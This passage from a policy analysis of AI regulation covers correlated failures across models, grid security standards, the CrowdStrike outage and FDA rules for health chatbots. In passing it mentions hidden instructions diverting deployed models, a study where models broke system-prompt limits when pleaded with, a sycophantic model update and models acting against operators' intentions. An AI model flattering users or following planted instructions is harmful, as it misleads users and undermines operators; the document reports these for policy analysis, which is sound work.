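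Local testing is the most useful of the three for ordinary mistakes. The hospital could keep 300 past cases with summaries that its doctors have approved, run each new version on them, and compare the results before switching. The developer can't do this, because it has neither the cases nor the doctors. But a small test says little about rare errors. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction p of summaries, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit:

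p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 clean results, the hospital can be fairly confident that the dangerous error rate is below 1%. If it issues 20,000 summaries a year, up to 200 drafts could still be dangerous, which is a strong reason to keep the doctor's review. Pooling cases from fifty similar hospitals would lower the upper limit to about 0.02%, or four drafts a year, and a sector body is well placed to organise that. It might have to negotiate with developers first, because six of the nine had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside testing.

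Together, these measures can make a model dependable enough for many particular jobs. They do much less about properties that a deployer has no reason or means to examine. A hospital can't tell from discharge summaries that a thief has copied the model's weights, or that the model gives useful help to someone attacking a power station. The hospital can use its contract to ask whether the developer has tested for such things, but it can't judge the answer and would suffer little of the harm if the answer were wrong. A profile that includes those controls therefore needs someone other than the deployer to check the developer's work.

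A deployer can stop using the model without the developer's cooperation, and this is its last resort when other measures fail. It works only if the hospital has a fallback, such as staff who can still write summaries unaided or a second product they have already tried. The hospital should also find out which model the second product uses, because products from different companies can run on the same model and share its faults.

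## Do many low-risk deployments add up to a high risk?

A hospital that keeps a backup product on a different model protects its own service, but it can't tell how many other organisations would lose theirs on the same day if its main model failed. Federal security ratings don't measure this combined risk either, because agencies never add them up across systems. The companies that run North America's power grid worked under a similar rule for years before their regulators addressed the combined risk it missed.

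### Low-impact systems on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. At first each company used its own method to decide which equipment was critical, and the rules didn't cover the rest. NERC later introduced common criteria that sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact levels, an approach it borrowed from NIST. Systems at the largest control centres are rated high, while those at smaller control centres, big power plants and major substations are rated medium. Any other system that could disrupt grid equipment within 15 minutes is rated low, and most systems are in this group.

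That is reasonable for one system at a time. Engineers design the grid to keep running after the loss of any single line or generator, since lightning and worn bearings already cause such failures. The grid should keep running just as well if a hacker trips the same line.

The criteria add up generation only within a single plant. A control system that could stop 1,500 megawatts of generation at a plant rates medium, because that is about the average reserve that grid operators hold against sudden losses. Two 800-megawatt units on one control network would therefore rate medium. Many companies split such networks when they discovered them, according to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), so the rule made the grid safer. But four 450-megawatt plants in different places would normally all rate low, though together they produce 1,800 megawatts.

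In December 2020 a security firm revealed that hackers had compromised Orion, SolarWinds' widely used network management program. Two months later NERC's board withdrew a planned change that might have allowed more systems to be rated low, and ordered a review of the whole low-rated category.

The reviewers agreed that each low-impact system was low-impact on its own. The main danger they found was a coordinated attack on many of them, which could disturb an entire interconnection, one of the large networks that make up the continent's grid. They ranked eight ways of mounting such an attack, with unauthorised remote access and malware that spreads from site to site at the top. At the time, companies didn't have to check who remote users were before letting them into a network that contained low-impact systems.

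NERC could have moved some of these systems up to medium. Its reviewers instead left the ratings alone and recommended extra controls for the whole low category. NERC put these into a new standard, CIP-003-11, which FERC approved unanimously in March 2026. It adds three controls at sites that outsiders can reach over a network:

- check the identity of remote users before letting them in
- protect passwords and other login details as they travel to the site
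- detect malicious communications to and between sites

FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) applies to 1,673 US organisations. FERC estimates that the paperwork will cost each of them $14,938 over three years, or about $25 million in total. It also expects each of the 406 small organisations to spend a one-time sum of roughly $19,000 to put the controls in place, but gives no such estimate for the larger ones. The cost is modest because the controls protect the routes an attacker would use to reach many sites, and a small substation doesn't have to meet every requirement that applies to a large control centre.

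The process was slow, however. Companies have 36 months to hire staff, buy equipment and rearrange their networks, so they needn't comply until mid-2029, more than eight years after the SolarWinds attack came to light. Two members of the public also objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders but not to act within a set time. FERC had raised a similar concern in its proposal (Federal Register, 2025), citing Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with links to China that had kept access to a small public utility's network. FERC added no response rules, partly because companies must already have plans for handling incidents. One of the objectors, Tammer Haddad, had also asked for regional centres where utilities could defend themselves jointly. Without some such arrangement, several companies could each detect a minor intrusion and nobody would recognise that the intrusions were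 part of a single attack.

### The utilities' point about likelihood

The utilities supported the new standard but warned against looking only at combined damage. In the American Public Power Association's *Comments of the Trade Associations*, six industry groups argued that regulators must weigh likelihood too:

risk of a joint attack = chance that it succeeds × combined damage

They accepted that an attack on many low-impact systems could do as much harm as an attack on one medium-impact system. But they thought an attack on many systems was less likely to succeed, because low-impact sites differ so much in their equipment, configuration and surroundings.

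The principle is sound, because a regulator shouldn't treat recipe apps like a nuclear plant just because there are a million of them. But the utilities' conclusion depends on the sites being different. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one site and needs to break into five. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of success is 1 in 100,000. If all five sites use the same remote access software and the attacker's only obstacle is finding a flaw in it, the chance is close to 10%.

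Deployers of one general-purpose model are often nearer to the second case. A hidden instruction that diverts the model in a bank's product has a fair chance of working in a hospital's product too. The products' filters and permissions differ somewhat, so success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other. Still, a regulator can't assume that an attack on many deployments is unlikely just because there are many of them.

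### Ten sectors with the same 1% risk

A small calculation shows how much a shared cause can matter. Imagine ten sectors, each with a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more sectors fail in the same year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10(0.01)(0.99⁹) − 45(0.01²)(0.99⁸) ≈ 0.011%

The three subtracted terms are the chances that no sector fails, that exactly one does, and that exactly two do.

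Now suppose that half of each sector's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a fault in a model they all use. There is a 0.5% chance each year that this cause strikes all ten sectors at once. Each sector also has a separate risk of just over 0.5%, which brings its total back to 1%. The chance that three or more fail together is now

0.5% + 0.0015% ≈ 0.50%

The second term covers years in which the shared cause doesn't occur but three sectors fail separately. The total is about 44 times the figure for independent failures, or once in 200 years instead of once in nearly 9,000.

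| | All risks independent | Half of each risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each sector's own assessment | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of sector failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance of three or more failures in a year | 0.011% | 0.50% |

Every sector can assess its own risk perfectly and still report 1%, whether failures are independent or share a cause. A shared cause concentrates failures in fewer years, so a regulator could look back on a decade without any and easily conclude that things were going well.

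The average number of failures is the same in both columns, so the difference matters only if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones, which they usually do. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but not if their computers have failed too. The hospitals will also be competing for the same repair staff.

The 50% share is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. Even if only a tenth of each sector's risk came from the shared cause, the chance of three or more failures would be about 0.11%, nearly ten times the figure for independent failures. A sector can't work out the share from its own records, because they don't show whether other sectors would have failed at the same time.

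### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so when it failed, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres lost systems on the same day.

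The cause was a tiny mismatch. CrowdStrike later explained that the update relied on 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it shouldn't have. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Counting machines would have understated the danger, because the customers who pay for this kind of protection include many large organisations that other people rely on. These customers had also installed Falcon as a security control. An auditor checking any one hospital's or airline's list of controls would have correctly ticked it off, with no reason to ask how many other organisations used the same product.

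Cautious customers weren't much safer either. They could choose to stay a version or two behind on the Falcon program itself, but that setting didn't apply to this type of update, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at about the same time. Pinning an AI model's version has a similar limit, since the filters around it can still change. CrowdStrike later promised to release this type of update in stages and give customers more control over when they received it.

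Supporters of the sector approach can reasonably reply that each sector's regulator can require a backup and a second supplier, without any central body. That would have worked during the July 2024 outage, because competing security products kept running and staff whose computers had crashed knew at once that they needed an alternative. The same remedy should also work when a hosted AI model goes offline.

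A backup model is a less reliable safeguard when the main model keeps running but gives bad answers, as GPT-4o did after a 2025 update made it flatter users. Staff may not realise that they need the backup. If they do switch to it, or use it to check the main model, it may make the same mistake.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop and can lose it to the same disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended.

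In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants with its own human reviewer or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either reviewer, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose the algorithm mistakenly ranks a weak applicant second. If both firms use it, the firm that chooses second hires that person. A separate reviewer would also have made mistakes, but probably wouldn't have made the same one.

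Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to use whatever the other firm did, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both kept their reviewers. The proof assumes that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on that list. It also assumes that the firm choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

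The effect disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best applicants. It also depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two hospitals that summarise different patients' records aren't competing, so the theorem doesn't show that they would do better with different models. Outside hiring, too, sensible choices by each organisation can leave the whole group worse off, and assessing one organisation at a time won't reveal this.

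Some later work is less critical of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that several common objections fail and that the remaining ones have some force but aren't decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market could lose and concludes that the danger to overall welfare isn't grave in such markets. These findings are useful correctives for hiring, but they have less bearing on a fault that hits hospitals and payment systems at the same time.

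### Do different models make different mistakes?

The second-supplier remedy assumes that models from different companies fail on different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. Good models agree when they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

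In the smaller group of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were somewhat more alike, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The researchers acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

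Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same people. With 20 different models, about 20% still got none, so the models' choices were far from independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of them were wrongly rejected.

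Newer studies have tested what an organisation gains by consulting several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

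Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time.

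Results on legal questions were similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

Comparing suppliers two at a time can also understate the risk of them all failing together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so keeping any of them as a backup would not help on problems like those. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted only 2.3%, though with so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3%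 to 8%.

### How much a second supplier helps

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined the remedy more directly. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest of the decision was more similar among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

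They then ran simulated markets in which AI traders, all using the same model, traded alongside random traders. When the models had sound information, more AI trading brought prices closer to the true value. When every AI trader read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Similar behaviour therefore amplifies the effects of a shared judgement, whether good or bad. However, each market had only one asset and one AI model, so the results don't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

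Some evidence is more favourable to mixing models. In tests of AI-written programs, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that failures tended to fall on the same inputs, but that stronger models failed in more distinct ways than weaker ones. This conflicts with the results on multiple-choice questions and trading, so the link between ability and shared mistakes may depend on the task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that voting among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also reports that combining different models brought less than half the improvement that would be expected if their failures were independent.

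Suppose, as a rough example, that a hospital uses one model to write summaries and a second to check them, and that the first makes a serious mistake in 200 of every 10,000. If the second model also errs 2% of the time, but independently of the first, it will miss about four of the 200. If it shares half of the first model's blind spots, it will miss about 100. The hospital would still be much better off with the second model, but a sector profile that treated the two models' errors as independent would understate the remaining errors by a factor of about 25.

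Regulators could get more from the remedy by asking how differently two models behave instead of which companies made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to ordinary prompts. Answers that compress unusually well together share more structure. When models voted in groups of five, the groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is small, but the comparison needs no access to the models' weights, so a sector body could run its own.

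People may be a better backup than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This suggests the hospital should use doctors as its fallback rather than a second product, though doctors are slower, more expensive and need regular practice to keep their skills.

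Even a good backup rule can fail if each sector writes it separately. Suppose health, banking and energy regulators all require a second supplier, and most firms choose the same one. If the main model failed, these firms would all switch to the backup in the same hour, and it might not have enough capacity. Each sector's plan would have looked sound, and only someone who knew which models all the sectors used could have seen the danger.

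NERC's solution could be adapted for AI. A recipe app could keep its low rating, but every deployer would have a few simple duties aimed at shared causes of failure, such as recording which model and version it uses and reporting serious faults to a common body. NERC could consider thousands of small sites together because it covered a whole industry. The common body for AI would need to cover many industries.

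Financial regulators have partly addressed this problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act provides for oversight of technology suppliers that are critical to finance, and the UK has a similar scheme for what it calls critical third parties. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that the UK scheme suits AI because a fault in a widely used model would simultaneously affect every firm that relies on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expected the UK to bring major AI providers into the scheme by the end of 2026. But both schemes exist to protect the financial system, so they could miss a model that hospitals and power companies depend on heavily but banks hardly use.

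## General chatbots used for medical advice

Financial regulators can reach a technology supplier through the banks that depend on it. When a person asks a chatbot about chest pain, no hospital or doctor is involved, so a health regulator has no such route. Medicine is a fair test of whether sector controls can reach a chatbot without an intermediary, since few sectors have stricter rules. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep many medical devices off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a device.

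### What the seller intends

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is roughly an instrument or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A bright lamp sold for reading is not a device, but it would probably become one if it were sold as a treatment for winter depression.

A seller can't determine a product's intended use just by declaring a harmless purpose. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), a federal regulation, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, the product's design, or how the seller distributes it. It can also consider whether the seller knows that people use the product for something the label doesn't mention.

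The regulation makes an exception for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification. A maker's knowledge that health care providers use such a device in another way is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. The exception does not cover a product that the agency has never reviewed and that patients use by themselves.

A product's intended use can also change between the manufacturer and the customer. A distributor that intends a different use from the manufacturer's has to supply labelling for it. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model therefore gives its product a medical purpose, regardless of what the model's developer intended.

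### The exemption for software that advises professionals

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The act exempts some clinical decision support, which is software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four criteria:

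- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines
- it offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on the software

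Under the guidance, software that helps assemble discharge papers is exempt if it meets these criteria. A hospital where a doctor reads and signs every AI-drafted summary could therefore probably use its tool without FDA review. A hospital that sends drafts straight to patients could not rely on the exemption, because FDA (2026) considers software a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers. However, the agency chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk products.

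The fourth criterion also depends on information that the hospital's supplier may not have. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe, in plain language, how the algorithm was developed and validated and what data it relies on. If the model's developer won't share that information, the supplier could lose the exemption.

The exemption also excludes software for urgent decisions. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest has no time to check the software's reasoning, and the FDA notes that people rely more on automated advice when they are in a hurry.

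### What changed in January 2026

The FDA loosened this guidance on 6 January without first asking for public comment, and reissued it with a minor correction later that month. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares it with the 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency has not declared the software exempt, so it can reverse this policy.

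One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would not regulate that software, but it would regulate a version that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance gives no cutoff between the two.

The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that, after the change, many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could reach clinics without the FDA vetting they probably would have needed before. Hospitals would then have to do more of the checking. None of the dozens of examples in the guidance is a general chatbot.

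### One model in three products

Suppose that a sepsis alarm, a drafting tool and a public chatbot all run on the same model.

| Product | Who receives the advice | Stated purpose | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Hospital staff | Detecting a life-threatening condition | Device |
| Discharge-summary drafts | A doctor who reviews them | Preparing discharge papers | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
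| General chatbot | Anyone | General assistance | Not treated as a device |

The FDA first considers whether a product has a medical purpose. The alarm and the drafting tool both do. The alarm fails the third and fourth criteria because staff must act on it at once, whereas a doctor has time to check the drafting tool's work. The FDA doesn't apply the criteria to the chatbot, because its seller claims no medical purpose. If it did, the chatbot would fail the third, since the person it advises is usually not a health professional.

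The regulator therefore applies its least strict rules to the product whose users are least able to spot a mistake. If the model confuses two medicines, a doctor checking a discharge summary may catch the error, but someone using a chatbot at home may take the wrong pill.

European law has a similar gap. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that language models come under medical-device rules when their makers intend them to influence clinical decisions. General-purpose models carry disclaimers against this use, but the public increasingly uses them this way.

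### Can instructions keep a model out of medicine?

A developer might try to keep a model from counting as a medical device by telling it not to act as one. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, using versions from May and October 2024.

The researchers' prompt described the model as a decision support tool used in a doctor's office but not authorised by the FDA. They instructed the model to support a professional's judgement and never to give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. A longer prompt added 48 examples quoted from the FDA's guidance.

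The researchers then gave each model three requests. The first asked for advice on preventive care for an imaginary patient. The second asked how to respond to one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), acute stroke or opioid overdose. In the third, the researchers posed as an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded with the model. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each figure below is based on 25 answers.

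| Device-like answers | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros refer only to final answers. With the short prompt, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice on preventive care in four of its 25 answers, then replaced it with an apology. In emergencies, the 48 examples did not change either model's overall rate of device-like advice. GPT-4 broke the rule every time even without the plea.

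Breaking the rule was sometimes useful. For example, GPT-4 recommended naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, which a bystander at an overdose needs to know about. The study measured whether instructions could keep a model within a legal category, not whether its advice would help the patient.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. This seems inconsistent with their sample of recommendations, in which Llama-3 suggested aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not reverse an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

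Both models are now badly out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, which may follow such instructions much better. That improvement would help only where somebody has given the instruction, and the developer of a general chatbot usually wants it to answer health questions. The FDA's 2026 concession on single recommendations would not have changed the emergency results, since it doesn't extend to urgent decisions.

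Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may need a way to authorise decision support that isn't tied to one medical use. They also mention vetting the company instead of each product, but caution that it is uncertain how well this would ensure safety. Either would be a considerable change for the FDA, which normally authorises a device for a particular use.

### What the consumer products promise

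People commonly use general chatbots for health questions. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, according to MedTech Dive. The share who have asked about any health problem must be at least as high. A quarter of the 500 million people using ChatGPT in April 2025 would be 125 million, though the study's participants may not be typical of users worldwide.

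ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI chose it because popular chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for health care and occasionally give dangerous answers. The ranking shows that patient safety experts take the problem seriously, but it does not measure how many people have been injured.

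OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA loosened its guidance. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI promises to help them understand test results and medical terms and prepare for appointments. In its announcement, OpenAI also says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*).

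In practice, it is difficult to separate the uses a provider promotes from those its disclaimer rules out. A user who uploads a blood test and asks what it means may only want to know what the abbreviations stand for, or may want to know whether it shows leukaemia. The second request is close to asking for a diagnosis, but users enter both in the same chat box.

In their Petrie-Flom article, students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile contrast ChatGPT Health, a standalone product, with Amazon's Health AI, which they describe as tied to a regulated part of the health system. A sector regulator therefore has somebody to hold responsible in Amazon's case.

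### What the FDA has done about chatbots

The FDA has so far left general chatbots alone. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reported that Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in January that the agency would not shut something down over one inaccurate result if it is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google". He compared trying to do so to trying to outrun a lion. His answer is reasonable for a single mistake, but it doesn't address who should act if a chatbot makes the same mistake thousands of times.

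That month the agency also largely gave up an attempt to judge products by what they do rather than by the company's stated purpose. It had earlier warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosis, even if the company sold the feature for wellness. Under its revised wellness guidance, the FDA may accept such a feature if the maker intends it solely for wellness and meets several other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the original warning had a weak legal basis.

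In August the FDA asked for views on generative AI in medical devices in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy. The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not settle which generative AI products count as devices.

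The manufacturer of a medical device would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company had trained the model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential files about their models, and device makers could refer to those files with permission. This would help when deployers can't get the information they need from developers. It wouldn't help users of general chatbots, because there is no device application for the files to support.

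The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to answer for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports weighing autonomy against consequences, but asks the FDA not to apply the term "device" to tools outside the statutory definition.

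When MedTech Dive reported on the paper, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing some AI, but none that used generative AI. It had admitted some generative AI products to a pilot scheme that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. Its maker entered the scheme because it openly offers therapy. The developer of a general chatbot has no therapy product to enter, even if some of the chatbot's conversations turn into therapy.

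States have been more active, but the Petrie-Flom Center describes their chatbot laws as narrow and focused mostly on transparency, consumer protection and children's safety. A law that requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine does not require anyone to test its medical advice.

### Looking at actual use instead of stated purpose

Martin and Peile argue that the FDA could close the gap with its existing powers. The agency can consider design and known use as well as advertising. They argue that leaving out safeguards against self-diagnosis is a design choice, which the FDA should treat as evidence of intent. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) similarly argues that models with therapy-like functions should come under device rules, citing documented harms, including suicides.

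This argument is strong for ChatGPT Health because OpenAI built it to read medical records and gave it a medical name, so the FDA wouldn't have to guess how people might use it. The argument is weaker for an ordinary chatbot. Google also knows that people search for their symptoms, and if that knowledge were enough, a search engine would be a medical device too. The FDA could answer that a chatbot applies information to one person's symptoms, which search results don't do, but it would need to defend that distinction in court.

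Financial law shows that a sector's rules can be based on conduct. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, so a disclaimer of intent matters less than it does in medicine. The act excludes genuine publications of general circulation, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters whose advice was not tailored to individual clients. A chatbot's answers often are tailored, but it is less clear whether its developer is in the business of giving investment advice. Legal advice is harder to generalise about because each state sets its own rules on who may practise law.

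Even if the FDA claimed jurisdiction over general chatbots, it would have trouble exercising that jurisdiction. The agency can usually review a product's medical function and leave the rest alone, but a chatbot uses the same weights and text box for medical questions, tax returns and poems. Federal agencies ran into this problem when they tried to rate their own chat assistants. If the FDA required a change to the model's training, that change could alter the model's answers on every other subject, and each new version might need another review.

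A rule based on known use could also discourage developers from measuring how people use their chatbots, since a count of users asking about chest pain could help prove that a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA could reduce this effect by requiring every large chatbot provider to report health use, but that requirement would apply to general products before anyone had decided that they were medical.

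### A duty on the general product

The alternative is to give the chatbot's provider some duties regardless of the product's stated purpose. These could include reporting serious injuries and, before each release, testing the product on common emergencies and checking that it tells people when to seek urgent care. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

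Health experts would still have plenty to do under this arrangement. A chatbot developer has no special knowledge of which symptoms doctors most often miss, so the FDA or a medical body could write the test cases and set the pass mark. Banking and legal bodies could add their own. However, these bodies would lose the power to decide whether the product comes under their rules.

The main danger is that developers would respond by making chatbots refuse health questions. That would protect developers but do little for someone who can't afford a doctor or needs to know about naloxone immediately. Pass marks would therefore have to penalise unhelpful refusals as well as wrong answers. The danger is probably greater under device regulation, since making a chatbot refuse to discuss illness would be an obvious way to keep it from being classed as a device.

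A separately branded health product is distinct enough for the FDA to regulate as a device. For an ordinary chatbot, a general duty that includes medical tests works better, because the provider can meet it without separating medicine from everything else. Someone with chest pain who asks an ordinary chatbot for advice has not chosen a health product or uploaded medical records, so only the general duty would help them.

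## Risks that belong to no sector

A health body can write tests for a chatbot's medical advice because it knows which mistakes hurt patients. No sector body has comparable knowledge when somebody steals a model's weights or uses a model to attack a power company in another country. The hospitals and banks that use the same model may never hear about the theft or the attack.

### Three questions about each risk

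The contracting office that dropped an availability enhancement knew the relevant facts and controlled the system, and an outage would mainly have hurt its own work. Those conditions suggest three questions to ask about any AI risk:

- Can one deployer observe it?
- Can that deployer's controls reduce it?
- Does the harm fall on people the sector answers to, such as a hospital's patients or a bank's customers?

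The questions organise the evidence but are not an established test, and reasonable people could disagree with several entries in the table below. They are useful mainly because each "no" calls for a different remedy. If a deployer can't observe a risk, somebody with a wider view has to look for it. If the deployer's controls can't reduce the risk, the duty belongs with whoever has controls that can. If outsiders suffer the harm, the deployer has little reason to spend money on preventing it unless a law or contract requires it.

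The table assumes that the developer hosts the model.

| Risk | Can one deployer observe it? | Can its controls reduce it? | Does the harm fall on people the sector answers to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | Yes, in its own decisions | Yes | Yes, loan applicants |
| Clinical error | Common errors yes, rare ones no | Yes | Yes, patients |
| Leaked customer data | Only leaks from its own systems | Partly | Yes, customers |
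| Malicious instructions hidden in documents | Sometimes | Partly | Usually, but sometimes outsiders |
| Theft of model weights | No | No | No, it could fall on anyone |
| Help with biological or cyber attacks | Rarely | Only among its own users | Mostly no |
| Large-scale manipulation | Rarely | Very little | No, it falls on the public |
| A model acting against its operators' intentions | Sometimes, and it is getting harder | Partly | Sometimes |

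The last three rows cover the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. These risks also take up much of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. The 2025 edition also covered bias and privacy, but the new edition leaves them to other bodies and concentrates on risks from the most capable models. That choice of scope doesn't show that sectors have bias and privacy under control.

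### Lending, clinical errors and customer data

A bank has the loan applications, the decisions and the repayment records, so it can compare how its model treats different groups. It can then change the approval cut-off, send doubtful cases to a person or stop using the model. But it can't see whether other banks with the same model would reject the same customer. A banking regulator could find that out by comparing several banks, so this risk still belongs to the sector.

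Clinical error suits sector-specific controls almost as well. A single hospital will miss rare mistakes, but a health body can pool cases from many hospitals, and a doctor's review reduces the danger in the meantime.

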